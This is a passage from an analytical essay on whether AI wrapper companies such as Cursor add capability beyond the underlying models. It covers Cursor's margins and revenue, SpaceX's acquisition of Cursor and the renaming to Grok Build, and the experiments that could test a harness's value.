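Losing OpenAI's models may do Cursor little damage. Its co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models handled only 5% of its AI traffic (Hart, 2026, *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*). *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (AlternativeTo, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since extended the access without giving an end date. Even a complete cut-off would not be evidence about the quality of Cursor's harness, which would work as well as before with the remaining models.

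### Revenue, margins and renewals

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of providing the service. It is usually 70% to 80% for established software companies, according to Newcomer, a newsletter on start-ups. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Cursor's gross margin was −23% in the quarter to January 2026. Cursor was therefore spending $1.23 to provide each dollar of service it sold.

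| Period | Cursor's revenue | Cursor's gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1 billion a year, annualised | not reported |
| Quarter to January 2026 | not reported | −23%, or about −31% with free users' costs |
| Spring 2026 | $2.7 billion a year, annualised | slightly positive |
| 14 August to 30 September 2026 | $608 million | not reported |

An annualised figure scales a short period's revenue to a full year, and companies have some choice of period. An investor told Zhu Yingli of companies that multiplied their best day's revenue by 365. The last figure in the table is more reliable because SpaceX reported that revenue to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026) on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网). It works out at about $4.6 billion a year. Cursor kept growing quickly even though Anthropic had been selling a direct competitor, Claude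 Code, since early 2025, so a wrapper company can sometimes survive when a model maker launches a similar product.

But some of this growth happened while Cursor charged less than it spent to provide the service. Customers may have come for the harness or for the subsidised computing, and we can't tell which from revenue alone.

Gross margins also depend on how a company classifies its costs. The Information reports that some start-ups record part of their spending on running models as marketing, which raises the margin without changing the total loss. Perplexity, an AI search company, announced a gross margin of about 60% for 2024, but it had classified about $33 million of computing and network costs, mostly for free and trial users, as research and development. According to the reporting that Zhu Yingli cites, including those costs makes the margin negative. That would require revenue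 below about $55 million, since 60% of $55 million is $33 million.

Cursor's return to a small profit had little to do with whether its harness had improved. The Next Web (2026) credits Composer, a model Cursor released in November 2025, and cheaper models from other companies. By April, Cursor was already making a profit on large business customers, who now bring in about 60% of its revenue, according to *The Self-Trained Model Race in AI Coding Tools* (2026). Switching to a cheaper model improves a company's margin even if the answers stay the same or get slightly worse.

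The broader figures are partial. The investment firm Bessemer found an average gross margin of about 25% among 20 AI companies it had chosen for their fast growth. Only 14 companies appeared on every list of the top 50 consumer AI products that the investment firm a16z published from 2023 to 2025. A company can drop off the list and still do good business, so this isn't a closure rate. An investor who looked at several dozen office-assistant start-ups early in 2026 told Zhu Yingli that fewer than ten were still going by August.

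Renewal rates would be better evidence of whether customers find a product worth paying for, but only if the company states the period they cover. The founder of the workflow product reported renewals of 70% to 80%. If that is a yearly rate, it is higher than that of the typical software company in the investor's comparison, which keeps 95% of its customers each month and so 54% after a year (0.95¹²). If it is a monthly rate, only 1% to 7% of customers would remain after a year.

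High failure rates are also normal in a new market. In TechRadar's *Bad news*, Jeff McMillan, who runs an AI company, predicts that most of today's 70,000 AI companies will be gone within five years. He cites the internet boom, in which about 50,000 American start-ups produced fewer than ten lasting giants, and the cloud computing industry that followed. There, the large providers absorbed companies selling infrastructure management tools, while thousands of companies selling applications did well. The cloud precedent is more hopeful for applications than the usual argument about wrappers. But this is an argument from market history, and most AI companies could close even if all their products improved on the bare model.

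### Cursor becomes a model company

Cursor's history shows how a wrapper company can respond to dependence on its suppliers. *Cursor Goes To War For AI Coding Dominance* (2026), a *Forbes* article copied on QOSHE, reports that managers opened a staff meeting on 5 January 2026 with slides titled "War Time". Over the holidays, employees had found that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote code well enough that developers could give an agent instructions and collect the finished work without reviewing every line. This made a code editor much less necessary.

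In April, Cursor agreed to develop AI with SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI. SpaceX would either invest $10 billion in Cursor or buy it for $60 billion, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). The two released Grok 4.5 in July, and SpaceX completed the purchase in August. Cursor said it wanted access to enough computing to build "stronger models that are also more economical to run", as Sunil (2026) reports in *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*. At the end of November SpaceX renamed the Cursor product Grok Build, already the name of its own command-line coding tool.

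For $60 billion, SpaceX got Cursor's harness along with its customers, its staff, its own models, a business with billions in revenue and a place to sell Grok. The price therefore doesn't show how much the market thinks a good harness is worth on its own. SpaceX paid in its own shares, so even the total depends on what those shares are worth.

SpaceX's use of the harness after the purchase is better evidence. AlternativeTo reports that the command-line tool keeps its old interface but now runs on Cursor's harness. SpaceX's engineers could examine both harnesses and kept Cursor's. They may have thought it worked better, or wanted to maintain one program instead of two.

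Training its own models makes a company like Cursor less dependent on other developers, but its results become harder to interpret. When Cursor ran only other companies' models, an outsider could at least try the same model elsewhere. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceX said Grok 4.5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks. Because Cursor helped to train Grok 4.5, a high score in Cursor's harness could come partly from the fit between the model and the harness. OpenEvidence's medical models raise the same difficulty.

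### Selling well and adding capability

The essay tool seems to have added little. Its customers left once they could get long texts from a chatbot for free, which suggests that they had been paying mainly for convenient access to a model. Even so, it had a net margin of about 50% for a year. Devv's search engine probably added more, because it gave programmers sources to check its answers against, and ChatGPT at the time often gave none. Devv still lost its market within months.

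Results in the controlled experiments don't always match commercial success either. Krohn-Grimberghe's page of specifications greatly improved a model's medical calculations, but it couldn't support much of a business because any competitor can paste it in. Claude Code did no better than a minimal harness on most of Liu and Han's software repairs, although Zhu Yingli writes that developers have come to prefer Claude Code to Cursor. They may like its interface, get it with a subscription they already have, or use it for longer work, where the harness matters more.

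Distribution can decide which product succeeds even when quality is the same. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance all released office assistants in 2026. From March to June, their three assistants accounted for two thirds of the growth in traffic across 17 such products. Tencent's Workbuddy gives each free user credits worth about 25 yuan a month, which would total 25 million yuan a month for a million users. A start-up with a better assistant would struggle to match that spending.

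Avoiding what the model makers are building does not guarantee success either. Kuse, a start-up that makes an AI workspace, spent a long time perfecting a way to read documents on a large canvas, partly because the model makers were all building chat windows. Its founder concluded that hardly anyone wanted to read documents that way. The workflow founder instead released an open-source version of the design tool Anthropic had just launched, and it soon earned more than his earlier product.

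### What would make a commercial claim evidence of capability

A vendor who claims that a product makes the model more capable has to say which model the product uses and what it is being compared with. "Our customers finish tasks twice as fast" might mean twice as fast as without AI, in which case most of the gain could come from the model. Testing the claim requires the same controls as the experiments, starting with a run of the same model in a minimal harness or its maker's own product, with the same computing budget and access to the customer's files.

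SpaceX could do this fairly cheaply, because it controls the model and has two harnesses for the same command-line tool, the old one and Cursor's. It could run Grok 4.5 in both, and in a loop with only a command line, on a few hundred tasks from private code. The difference in results between the two harnesses would be a much better guide to what SpaceX bought than the price, though it would apply only to Grok and to that kind of work.

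Companies with many users can also run experiments on them. A coding company could give a new verification loop to a random half of its customers, keep the model and price the same for everyone, and compare how much of each group's generated code is still in use a month later. It could also compare renewals, as long as it counts everyone who started, including those who left in the first week. An investor who sees only that revenue tripled after the loop came out can't tell whether the loop, a newer model or a lower price was responsible.
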